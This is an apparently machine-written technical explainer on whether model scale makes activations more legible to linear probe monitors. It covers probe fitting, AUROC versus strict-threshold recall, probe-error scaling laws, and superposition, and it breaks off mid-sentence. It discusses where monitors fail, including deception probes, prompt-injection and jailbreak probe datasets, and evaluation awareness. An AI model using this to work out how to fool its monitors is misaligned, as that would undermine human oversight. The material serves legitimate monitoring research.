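# Does scale make language model internals more or less legible to linear monitors?

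## What a linear monitor reads, and what "more legible" could mean

A linear monitor is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it runs and flags when they indicate a chosen concept, such as falsehood or harmful intent. It needs almost no extra compute, because the model already produces the numbers and the monitor only takes a weighted sum of them. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the monitorability of an AI system as how well people can tell what the system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The numbers inside the model are part of that evidence. Researchers disagree about whether they become easier or harder to read as models grow, partly because "grow" and "easier to read" can each mean several things.

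### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result to that token's list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream and its length the model's width. An activation is the list's values at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

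OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and a width of 2,048. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 activations, or about 3.3 million numbers, which is too many to read by eye. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained copies of a language model to translate activations into sentences. A linear monitor is far cruder because it reduces an activation to one score for one concept chosen in advance.

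### How to build a probe

The classifier in a linear monitor is a linear probe, which is built from labelled texts. One dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) consists of pairs of short factual statements, one true and one false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, but replacing "Army" with "Marine Corps" makes it false. Because the rest of the wording is identical, it is hard for a probe to score well using vocabulary alone. On many public safety datasets, vocabulary alone is enough to predict the label, and probes score almost perfectly after a few dozen examples.

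Next, the researcher runs every text through the model and records an activation, h, at one layer. A text has many tokens, so the researcher must choose which to use. Wu and Wei use the last token for their simpler probe, while *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages over all of them.

Then comes the fit. The probe's score for an activation is

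s = w · h + b

which means: multiply each entry of h by a weight, add up the products, and add a constant b. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and searches for the w and b that make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. A quicker method skips the search. It averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and takes the difference between the two means as w. Either way, w has as many entries as the activation and so points somewhere in the same space. That is the concept direction, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

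For example, suppose three harmful prompts give the three-dimensional activations (3, 2, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 2), and three harmless ones give (1, 1, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 2). The harmful mean is (3, 1, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 2, 1), so w = (2, −1, 0). With b = 0, the harmful prompts score 4, 3 and 8, and the harmless ones 1, −3 and 2. A threshold of 2.5, halfway between the scores of the two means, separates the two groups. The direction w does this by combining the first two entries. No single entry would be enough, because a harmful and a harmless prompt both have a 2 in first place, and the second and third entries also overlap.

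The threshold usually depends on what rate of false alarms is acceptable. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only 5% or 1% of them score above it.

A real probe also has far more parameters than the toy one. Reblitz-Richardson fitted 2,048 weights and a constant to 64 training texts per concept. With so many weights and so few texts, some choice of w will separate the texts under almost any labelling, even a random one, so the probe has to be tested on texts held back from training. Even a probe that does well on those may have memorised which words go with which label. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues check for this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) with a control task. They assign each word a random label, train a second probe on those labels, and subtract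 its score from the real probe's.

### Why a weighted sum can find a concept

The usual justification for linear probes is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. It approximates the activation for a text x as h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of one concept and each ρ(x) is the strength of that concept in the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) cites older evidence that the step from "women" to "men" roughly matches the step from "queen" to "king". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, in which every concept has a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some do. The strong form has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because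 finding a concept without a linear direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, one place in the network, one concept and one dataset. They also distinguish concepts that a probe can decode from concepts that the model uses in later computation. A probe alone can only establish that a concept can be decoded.

A space of 2,048 dimensions has room for only 2,048 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model may well need more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the name superposition to storing more concepts than there are dimensions, using directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a readout for one concept also picks up a false signal from other concepts active in the same text. Superposition can hide a concept from a linear probe without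 removing it from the model. In an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), two rarely active concepts share a single dimension. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear decoder explains only half the variance of each.

Sparse autoencoders approach the same problem without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction matches one concept. Researchers have to work out what the directions stand for after training, whereas with a probe they name the concept before looking for its direction.

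### Scoring a probe

The most common score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose we add a harmless question about how locks work to the toy example. Its activation is (4, 3, 5), so its score is 5. The three harmful and four harmless prompts then make twelve pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in ten of them, so AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

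Probe error is 1 minus AUROC, which is 0.17 here. Wu and Wei prefer it because AUROC cannot exceed 1, so steady progress near that limit looks like a plateau. Raising AUROC from 0.90 to 0.95 and then to 0.975 halves the error each time, though the second gain in AUROC looks smaller.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of positives caught and the share of negatives passed at a given threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, the toy probe catches all three harmful prompts and passes three of the four harmless ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.875. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of positives caught when the threshold keeps false alarms within a set limit. If the toy monitor may raise no false alarms, the threshold has to go up to 5, and the monitor then catches one of the three harmful prompts.

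AUROC can be high while recall is very low. If six of 100 harmless prompts outscore every harmful prompt, and every harmful prompt outscores the other 94, AUROC is 0.94. But a monitor allowed only five false alarms on those 100 prompts has zero recall, because any threshold low enough to catch a harmful prompt also flags all six. AUROC averages over all thresholds, while an operator has to pick one, usually a strict one.

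*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports almost exactly this problem. A probe predicted whether an agent, a model that uses tools, would follow instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Its AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 cases. Some of the gap comes from how Gao counted false alarms. Each case had ten attempts, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted toward the 5% limit. A 5% rate per attempt would compound to about 40% over ten independent attempts, so the threshold had to be much stricter than 5% per attempt. The sample was also slightly smaller than the minimum of 40 cases that Gao had set beforehand. Neither problem affects Gao's result on high-stakes requests, where a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% at the threshold meant for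 5% false alarms. If one request in a thousand were high-stakes, a monitor with exactly those rates would raise about 78 false alarms for every correct one.

AUROC is useful for comparing models because, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) points out, it does not depend on the mix of positives and negatives, which can differ between models. Most evidence on scale is reported as AUROC, so it is better evidence of how well probes rank examples than of how many harmful examples a deployed monitor would catch.

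### What "more legible" could mean

The simplest meaning of "more legible" is that a linear probe is more accurate when labels are plentiful. Wu and Wei find that probe error falls as the number of labels grows, then levels off at a floor that depends on the model. A lower floor means that a linear probe can read more from the activations.

A model could also be more legible because a probe needs fewer labels to get near its floor. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, Wu and Wei estimate that a larger probe, which reads every layer at every token, needs 8,200 labels on the 0.5-billion-parameter model to cover half the distance from chance to the floor, and 240 on the 72-billion model. The number of labels matters because each new model needs a new probe. Needing fewer labels does not guarantee a lower floor. On the 32-billion model, for example, the last-token probe does better below about 9,100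 labels, and the all-layer probe does better above that.

"More legible" could also have a third meaning, that the probe keeps working on new kinds of text. Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for 5% false alarms on a tidy collection of written instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the linear probe flagged about 20% of the harmless prompts. A failure like this can come from the threshold alone, and resetting it on fresh harmless prompts from real users then fixes the problem. The failure is more serious if the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, because then no threshold helps.

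Some researchers call a network more legible when each concept occupies fewer components. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) look for this with sparse probes, which are limited to a handful of neurons, the individual units inside a layer. The number of neurons a concept occupies depends on the choice of coordinates. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts that align with two neurons. Rotating the space by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both concepts, but no information is lost. An ordinary linear probe can weight every neuron, so it would read either version equally well. Fewer components per concept would help a person who inspects the network by hand, but might not help a linear monitor.

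Finally, "more legible" could mean that a probe trained on one model transfers more easily to another. A probe with 2,048 weights cannot be applied directly to an activation of 4,096 numbers, and there is no reason to expect two models of equal width to use corresponding entries for the same things. Transferring a probe therefore requires a map between the two activation spaces, which researchers can fit by running the same texts through both models. If such maps work better for larger models, adapting a monitor from one model to the next would require fewer new labels.

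### What can grow

"Scale" usually means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Width and depth often rise with it, but they do not have to, as three Ai2 models that Reblitz-Richardson probed show.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 1.5 billion | 2,048 | 16 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9 billion, of which 1.3 billion active | 2,048 | 16 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.3 billion | 4,096 | 32 |

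OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer contains 64 small subnetworks and uses eight of them for each token. It has more than four times the parameters of OLMo-2 1B, but the activations a probe reads have the same length, or width, in both models. OLMo-2 7B has only slightly more parameters than OLMoE but twice the width and twice the layers. Arguments about crowding depend on width, so comparing models by parameter count can miss the relevant difference.

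Model width and depth also affect the probe. A probe on a wider model has more weights, so it can fit more patterns, including accidental ones. A deeper model has more layers to choose from, so a researcher who reports the best layer is more likely to get a high score by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues avoid this selection problem by choosing the layer on the probe's training data.

Training data can grow while the network stays the same size. Wang and colleagues probed two models, of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, at 19 training checkpoints, and probe performance usually rose from start to finish. Capability, or what a model can do on tests, depends on network size, training data and training methods. A recent small model can outperform an older one several times its size, which makes it unclear which of the two counts as "larger".

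### Three views

Some researchers hold that larger models are easier to read because they separate concepts more cleanly along single directions. Others expect the number of concepts to outgrow the model's width, so that interference makes each concept harder to read. A third view is that probe scores improve mainly because larger models know more. A probe can't separate true statements from false ones if the model never learned the difference, so scores would rise with knowledge even if the way models store it stayed the same.

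## The view that larger models are easier to read

The argument for this view is that training rewards better prediction of the next token, and larger models have more ways to achieve it. A small model has to rely on surface cues, such as which words tend to occur together, while a larger one has the capacity to compute more abstract properties, such as whether a statement is true, that help it predict many kinds of text. If the model stores such a property along one direction, a linear probe can read it with a single threshold.

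### Why abstract concepts suit a linear probe

A linear probe's threshold is a flat boundary through the activation space. Suppose a small model records only whether the city and country in a statement match and whether the statement contains the word "not". A probe gives these properties weights m and n and adds a constant b.

| Statement | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | m + b |
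| Paris is in Japan | false | b |
| Paris is not in France | false | m + n + b |
| Paris is not in Japan | true | n + b |

The probe should give true statements positive scores and false ones negative scores. But the scores of the two true statements add up to m + n + 2b, and so do the scores of the two false ones. That sum would have to be both positive and negative, so no choice of weights works. If a larger model also computes whether a statement is true and stores the result along a separate direction, the probe can put all its weight on that direction. This is also useful for the model's own computation, because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream and can read a property stored this way with little computation.

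Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one possible reason why tracking truth would help a model predict text. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the rest of it better. They trained a one-layer toy model on data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, but it needed much longer training to learn to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions then improved further. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this account. The toy experiment followed one model through training and did not compare sizes, so it supports the link between better prediction and a linear truth direction. The link between size and better prediction comes from older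 work on scaling laws, which found that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow.

### Early evidence on place, time and truth

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Meta's Llama-2 models, recorded the activation at the last token of each name, and fitted a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates, using the names of historical figures, the titles of works of entertainment, and newspaper headlines. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

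| What the linear probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Publication dates of headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

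All six scores rise at each step in model size. Gurnee and Tegmark also tried a more flexible probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden neurons, but it never raised R² by more than 0.02. A weighted sum could therefore recover nearly all the information about place and time that the more flexible probe could at this point in the network.

The gains from scale are much more convincing for dates than for New York City. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the published scores with a floor, the score that surface features of the text reach on their own. For New York City, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.33. The 7B model's score of 0.219 is below that, and the 70B model's 0.359 is too close to it to tell apart, so the gain may only mean that the larger model makes better use of spelling. For dates, the headline probe covers 21% of the distance from the floor to the best attainable score on the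 7B model, and 54% on the 70B model. For songs, films and books, the probes cover at least 71% on the 7B model and at least 85% on the 70B model.

The gain also shrinks when a probe is tested on places unlike those in its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Lower is better, and random guesses would score 0.5. The average hardly changed with model size, at 0.170 for the 7B model, 0.156 for the 13B and 0.164 for the 70B. For headlines from a year left out of training, however, the same measure fell from 0.264 to 0.200 as size increased. Better accuracy on familiar kinds of examples therefore came with better generalisation for headlines but not for places.

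Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked at the abstraction argument more directly. They wrote simple true and false statements that Llama-2 models very likely understood, so that differences between models would have little to do with how many facts each had learned. They plotted the models' activations along the two directions of greatest variation. This method uses no labels, so true and false statements separate in the plot only if truth, or something correlated with it, accounts for much of the variation.

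Marks and Tegmark compared how models of three sizes represent statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated within each set, but in opposite directions, so a probe trained on "larger" statements would label true "smaller" statements false and false ones true. In the 70B model, true and false statements separated in the same direction in both sets. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression from early to late layers of the 13B model for statements about cities and their negations.

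Their explanation is that several properties can correlate with truth. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and that association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China". If association accounts for more of the variation than truth does, the direction from false to true in plain statements is the opposite of the direction in negated ones. As truth becomes more prominent, the directions line up. A monitor's probe trained on one kind of statement would then transfer better to others. The evidence for the effect of size is thin, though, consisting of plots from three models in one family.

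Researchers had already studied the effect of scale more systematically in image models. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of models that match images with captions. Accuracy rose consistently as the models and their training data grew. Among models trained on the same data, the results fell along a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

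### Two scaling laws for probe error

Wu and Wei looked for the same kind of regularity in safety probes for language models and found the strongest evidence for this view. They needed datasets hard enough for probes to keep improving, so they built six from minimal pairs like the two statements about Bruce Darnell's military service, which differ only in the words that decide the label.

The truth dataset, which supplied the Darnell statements, tests a probe on types of fact absent from its training data. For example, a probe trained on birthplaces might have to judge claims about political parties. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes a true or false claim and the assistant agrees in the same words either way. The policy dataset shows the same content with one of two rules, and the content breaks only one of them. The general harm dataset pairs harmful requests with harmless twins. One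 request asks which printer can produce passable "twenty pound" notes, and its twin replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". The jailbreak dataset puts such pairs inside text designed to make a model comply, such as a role-play scenario. The prompt injection dataset hides them in material that an agent reads, such as an e-mail or a web page.

Wu and Wei then trained probes on 20 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The models came from five families and ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million. They compared the last-token probe, which reads a single layer, with the all-layer probe, which smooths its scores along the text and uses the highest one. On Qwen2.5 7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the all-layer probe has 100,352.

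The first law relates error to size. With a million labels on the truth dataset, the all-layer probe's error fell from 0.18 on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the 72B model. The seven models in the family lie close to the curve

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. A is the predicted error for a model with one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls. Each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Halving the error takes about 23 times as many parameters. No model's error is more than 0.012 from the curve.

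The second law adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

A probe with no labels performs at chance, an error of 0.5. The difference 0.5 − E(N) is the distance from chance to the model's floor, and the fraction B / (B + D√N) is the share of that distance left to cover. For Qwen2.5 on the truth dataset, B = 3,400.

With 10,000 labels, the predicted error is about 0.144 for a 7B model and about 0.076 for a 72B model, which has a lower floor and is also closer to it. For the 7B model, the floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22), or 0.098, which is 0.402 below chance. The share of that distance still to cover is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × √7), or 0.114, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.402 × 0.114. For the 72B model, the floor is 0.059 and the share still to cover is 0.039.

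The second law is only a rough fit. It predicts an error of 0.144 for the 7B model at 10,000 labels, but the measured error did not fall to 0.15 until about 16,000 labels. Across the 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and label count, the predictions are typically off by 0.030 and at worst by 0.115. A larger model can also need more labels than a smaller one. To reach an error of 0.20, the 3B model needed 3,100 labels and the 7B model needed 6,200.

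According to the √N term, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance. The exponent of one half fits well across the five families together, but the best value for single families ranges from 0.11 to 0.64. On Qwen2.5, the estimated number of labels needed to cover half the distance falls from about 1,800 for the smallest model to 15 for the largest, even though the last-token probe grows from 896 weights to 8,192 and might be expected to need more labels. A probe can find a useful direction from 15 examples only if that direction stands out from everything else that varies between them, as the abstraction argument predicts.

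### Differences between families, tasks and probes

Probe error falls with model size in all five families, but at very different rates. The table gives the factor by which each doubling of size multiplies error on the truth dataset with a million labels.

| Family | Sizes probed | All-layer probe | Last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4, from 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | 4, from E2B to 31B | 0.79 | 0.73 |
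| Qwen2.5 | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3, from 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.96 |

For the all-layer probe, halving the error would take about two and a half doublings of model size in Qwen3.5 and nearly ten in Ministral-3. Some of this spread may be noise from families with few sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted their curve to just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models at a time, α ranged from −0.08 (error rose with size) to 0.57. With three or more neighbouring sizes, α was always positive, and it stabilised once the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Only Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 cover that wide a range. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than any found over comparable ranges of Qwen2.5, so at least those differences are probably real.

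The families also differ at equal size. The fitted curve for Qwen3.5 gives an error of about 0.055 at 9 billion parameters, matching that of the 72B model in the older Qwen2.5 family. Training matters too. Wu and Wei probed OLMo-3 7B at several points during its training, and the last-token probe's error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the finished model. A newer small model might therefore be easier to read than an older large one.

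On Qwen2.5, each doubling of model size multiplies the all-layer probe's error by 0.75 for general harm and sycophancy, and by 0.86 to 0.89 for the other four tasks. The probe needed 560,000 labels to reach an error of 0.10 on general harm with the 0.5B model, but only 120 with the 72B model. Truth was harder, and no Qwen2.5 model reached an error of 0.05 even with a million labels. The fitted error falls with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, though for policy violations in Gemma-4 it falls by only about 3% per doubling.

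The last-token probe's results are the most relevant to linear monitors because this probe is about as simple as a monitor can be. It follows the same size law, and in four of the five families its error falls faster with size than the all-layer probe's. With a million labels on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model, its AUROC on the truth dataset is 0.08 lower than the all-layer probe's. On the 32B and 72B models the gap is under 0.005, so one layer at one token contains nearly all the information about truth that the all-layer probe can find.

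Its learning curve has a different shape, however. Error falls more gradually as labels accumulate, so Wu and Wei had to add a constant g to the second law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

Setting g to 1 gives the original law. For the last-token probe on Qwen2.5, g is 0.61 and B is about 300. The low B means this probe makes much of its progress early, and the low g means the rest is slow.

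Extra layers do not explain the trend, although larger models usually have more of them and the all-layer probe reads every one. Wu and Wei tested three pairs of models that differ in size but have equal numbers of layers, such as the 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models with 28 each. On average over the six tasks, the all-layer probe's error fell by as much as the size law predicts, and the last-token probe's error fell in all 18 comparisons. Width is harder to rule out because it grows with the number of parameters. It predicted the error of a model left out of the fit about as well as parameter count did over all six tasks, and slightly better on truth alone.

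Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their size can be measured by total or active parameters. The Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones has a last-token probe error of 0.044. The Qwen3.5 curve gives an error of 0.028 for a standard model with 35 billion parameters and 0.089 for one with 3 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the measured error is closer to the value for 35 billion. A similar Gemma-4 model shows the same pattern, so parameters that are inactive for a given token still seem to make the model easier to probe.

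### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei tested their size law on models left out of the fit, since a law could fit past results by chance. They fitted it to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up, with the most labels available. Of 72 predictions, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. A straight line through the two largest fitted models was within 0.02 in 54% of cases.

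A tolerance of 0.02 is generous when the error is small. It is more than a third of the 0.056 measured on the 72B model. Wu and Wei therefore also counted how many predictions were within 25% of the measured error. The law's predictions were that close 72% of the time, compared with 49% when assuming that the next model would have the same error as the last. The typical prediction was off by 19%, which is useful for planning but not precise.

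The law also worked over larger jumps in model size. It predicted the error on the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models from the 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no change. Predictions were worse for smaller numbers of labels. Over whole learning curves, only 47% of predictions for one size up were within 0.02.

The laws can also help choose a probe. Laws fitted on Qwen2.5 models up to 14B predicted that the all-layer probe would overtake the last-token probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, close to the measured crossing. Over a random sample of models, tasks and numbers of labels, choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of using the last-token probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above that did so 68% of the time.

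### Evidence from other models and concepts

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026), in *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling*, studied probes that detect when a model produces an output it "knows" is wrong. Across 12 models from 0.5 billion to 176 billion parameters, AUROC rose by about 5% for each tenfold increase in size. The correlation was 0.81, so size accounts for roughly two thirds of the variation between models. Truth probes on Qwen2.5 improved at a similar rate, from an AUROC of 0.82 on the smallest model to 0.944 on the largest, or nearly 0.06 per tenfold increase. The two groups used different tasks and partly different models. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the gain can't stay fixed indefinitely, and a power law in error is a more plausible way to extend the trend.

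Nordby and colleagues found probes that read a single layer less reliable. The best layer varied between models and tasks, and on some kinds of deception these probes failed completely. Combining probes from several layers raised AUROC by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78%, to 0.91, on a test in which the model is under pressure to hide harmful knowledge. If the 78% is a relative gain, the single-layer probe scored about 0.51 on the second test, which is no better than chance. They also found that the direction for deception rotates gradually from layer to layer, which explains why a probe tied to one layer is fragile. The near tie between Wu and Wei's two probes on large models may therefore hold only for simple concepts, such as the truth of a short statement.

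Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, report a power law for a very different concept, whether the model is being tested or in real use. They used linear probes on 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters. The families average fewer than four models each, and the Qwen2.5 results suggest that slopes from so few sizes are unreliable. With more sizes per family, the trend is uneven and sometimes reversed. This study therefore supports the view less strongly than the results on truth and harm do.

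### How far the results reach

Wu and Wei's main results are for base models, but the models that companies deploy have had further training. They also ran a smaller check on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, using the last-token probe on the truth dataset with up to 100,000 labels. The trend held in these models. With the most labels, the probe's error was 13% to 40% lower than on the corresponding base model, and it fell slightly faster as model size increased. But the laws fitted on base models overestimated the assistants' error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average, so anyone monitoring an assistant would have to refit them. No one has fitted the laws to the other five tasks on assistant models.

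Wu and Wei's largest model has 72 billion parameters, while Nordby and colleagues' largest has 176 billion. Wu and Wei found no sign of the error levelling off within their range. They fitted equations that allow for a minimum error that no increase in model size or labels could remove, and estimated this minimum at zero for five tasks and at most 0.002 for policy violations. These fits would not reveal a limit that appears only in models much larger than 72 billion parameters.

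Relying on AUROC is another weakness, because a monitor has to work at one strict threshold. Wu and Wei partly addressed this by refitting the laws to the share of positives that a probe misses when it may flag only 1% or 0.1% of negatives. The laws fit about as well as before, so the pattern is not limited to AUROC. However, the negatives came from the same datasets, and ordinary user traffic would look different. The jailbreak probes were also trained and tested on the same 261 kinds of wrapper, so their falling error is not evidence that probes on larger models handle new attacks better.

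Finally, all six datasets consist of fixed texts that the probed models did not write. In the sycophancy dataset, the assistant's agreement is already part of the text. The jailbreak and prompt injection examples all end with the same refusal, whatever the probed model would have done. The results therefore show how well probes read the content of a text, and part of the improvement on truth may come from larger models knowing more facts. Detecting a model's own dishonesty is a different task, and *Did you lie?* (2026) tests detectors on models trained or prompted to keep a secret.

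## The view that larger models pack in too many concepts to read cleanly

On this view, a larger model predicts text better partly because it represents more concepts, such as lesser-known people and finer distinctions, and all of them share the residual stream with the concept a monitor is looking for. Once the number of concepts exceeds the model's width, the model has to store them in superposition, so the monitor's score includes interference from other active concepts. If the number of concepts grows faster than width, interference should eventually exceed the signal, according to this argument.

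The last step of this argument is weak because interference depends mostly on how many concepts are active at once, and hardly at all on how many the model stores.

### The toy model behind the argument

The argument comes from an experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. Each number is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

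h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h represents an activation, and each column of W is the direction of one concept. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b holds one constant for each concept. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ close to x, with more weight on concepts that the researchers marked as important.

How many of five concepts a network stores in two dimensions depends on how often the concepts are active. If they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones in a dimension each and drops the other three. If each is inactive 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, as directions that form a pentagon.

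The network trades off the error from dropping a concept, which arises whenever that concept occurs, against the interference that storing it causes with other concepts. The overlap of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their entries, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In a regular pentagon, each direction has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. When one concept is active at strength 1, the raw readouts for the other four are 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. ReLU removes the negative ones, and a slightly negative b reduces the positive ones. Without ReLU, storing more concepts than dimensions never lowers the network's total error.

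A monitor's threshold can do some of the same filtering. At a threshold of 0.5, a single active neighbour does not trigger a monitor for one of the five concepts. But if both neighbours are active at full strength, they together contribute 0.62 and cause a false alarm.

Concepts in language are probably much rarer than those in this experiment. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of people with a modest public profile, whom a language model may have learned about although they presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. A model would therefore benefit a lot from superposition. The paper also warns about a simple monitor that flags activations similar to those of known deceptive examples. Under superposition, unrelated concepts can have positive overlap, so the similarity can be misleading.

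### What happens as the network gets wider

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) adapted the toy model to study width. They made some concepts more common than others, as some words are in real text. They also changed weight decay, which normally pulls weights towards zero during training, to control how many concepts the network stored.

Ordinary weight decay produced weak superposition, in which a network of width m stores roughly the m most common concepts and ignores the rest. Its loss, or prediction error, comes from the ignored concepts and depends on how common they are. If the i-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, the network would have to be 32 times as wide to halve the loss.

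Reversing the weight decay, so that it pulled each direction towards length 1, produced strong superposition. The network then stored all 10,240 concepts in as few as eight dimensions, and loss fell roughly as 1/m. The fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of concept frequency.

The explanation is geometric. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n at least m, the largest overlap is at least

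√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than m, this bound is close to 1/√m. Loss depends on squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m. However, n directions can all meet the bound only if n is at most m(m + 1)/2. In the toy model, the roughly m²/2 most common concepts had overlaps near the minimum, while rarer ones had much larger overlaps.

That crowding could be a problem for monitors, which often look for rare things such as deception. But wider models have more room for rare concepts too. By this rule, a width of 4,096 fits about 8 million well-separated concepts, and a width of 8,192 fits about 34 million. Rare concepts would become more crowded only if the number of concepts grew faster than the square of the width.

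Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a concept, with its direction given by its row in the output head, the matrix that converts the final activation into a score for each token. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models from published results.

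These results are often cited as evidence that language models are in strong superposition, but they don't suggest that wider models are harder to read. For a fixed set of concepts, a wider model has less interference.

### The noise in a monitor's score

The same geometry gives the noise in a linear monitor. Suppose the monitored concept has a direction of length 1 and the probe reads along it. The concept is present at strength f, and k other concepts are active at strength 1. The score is then

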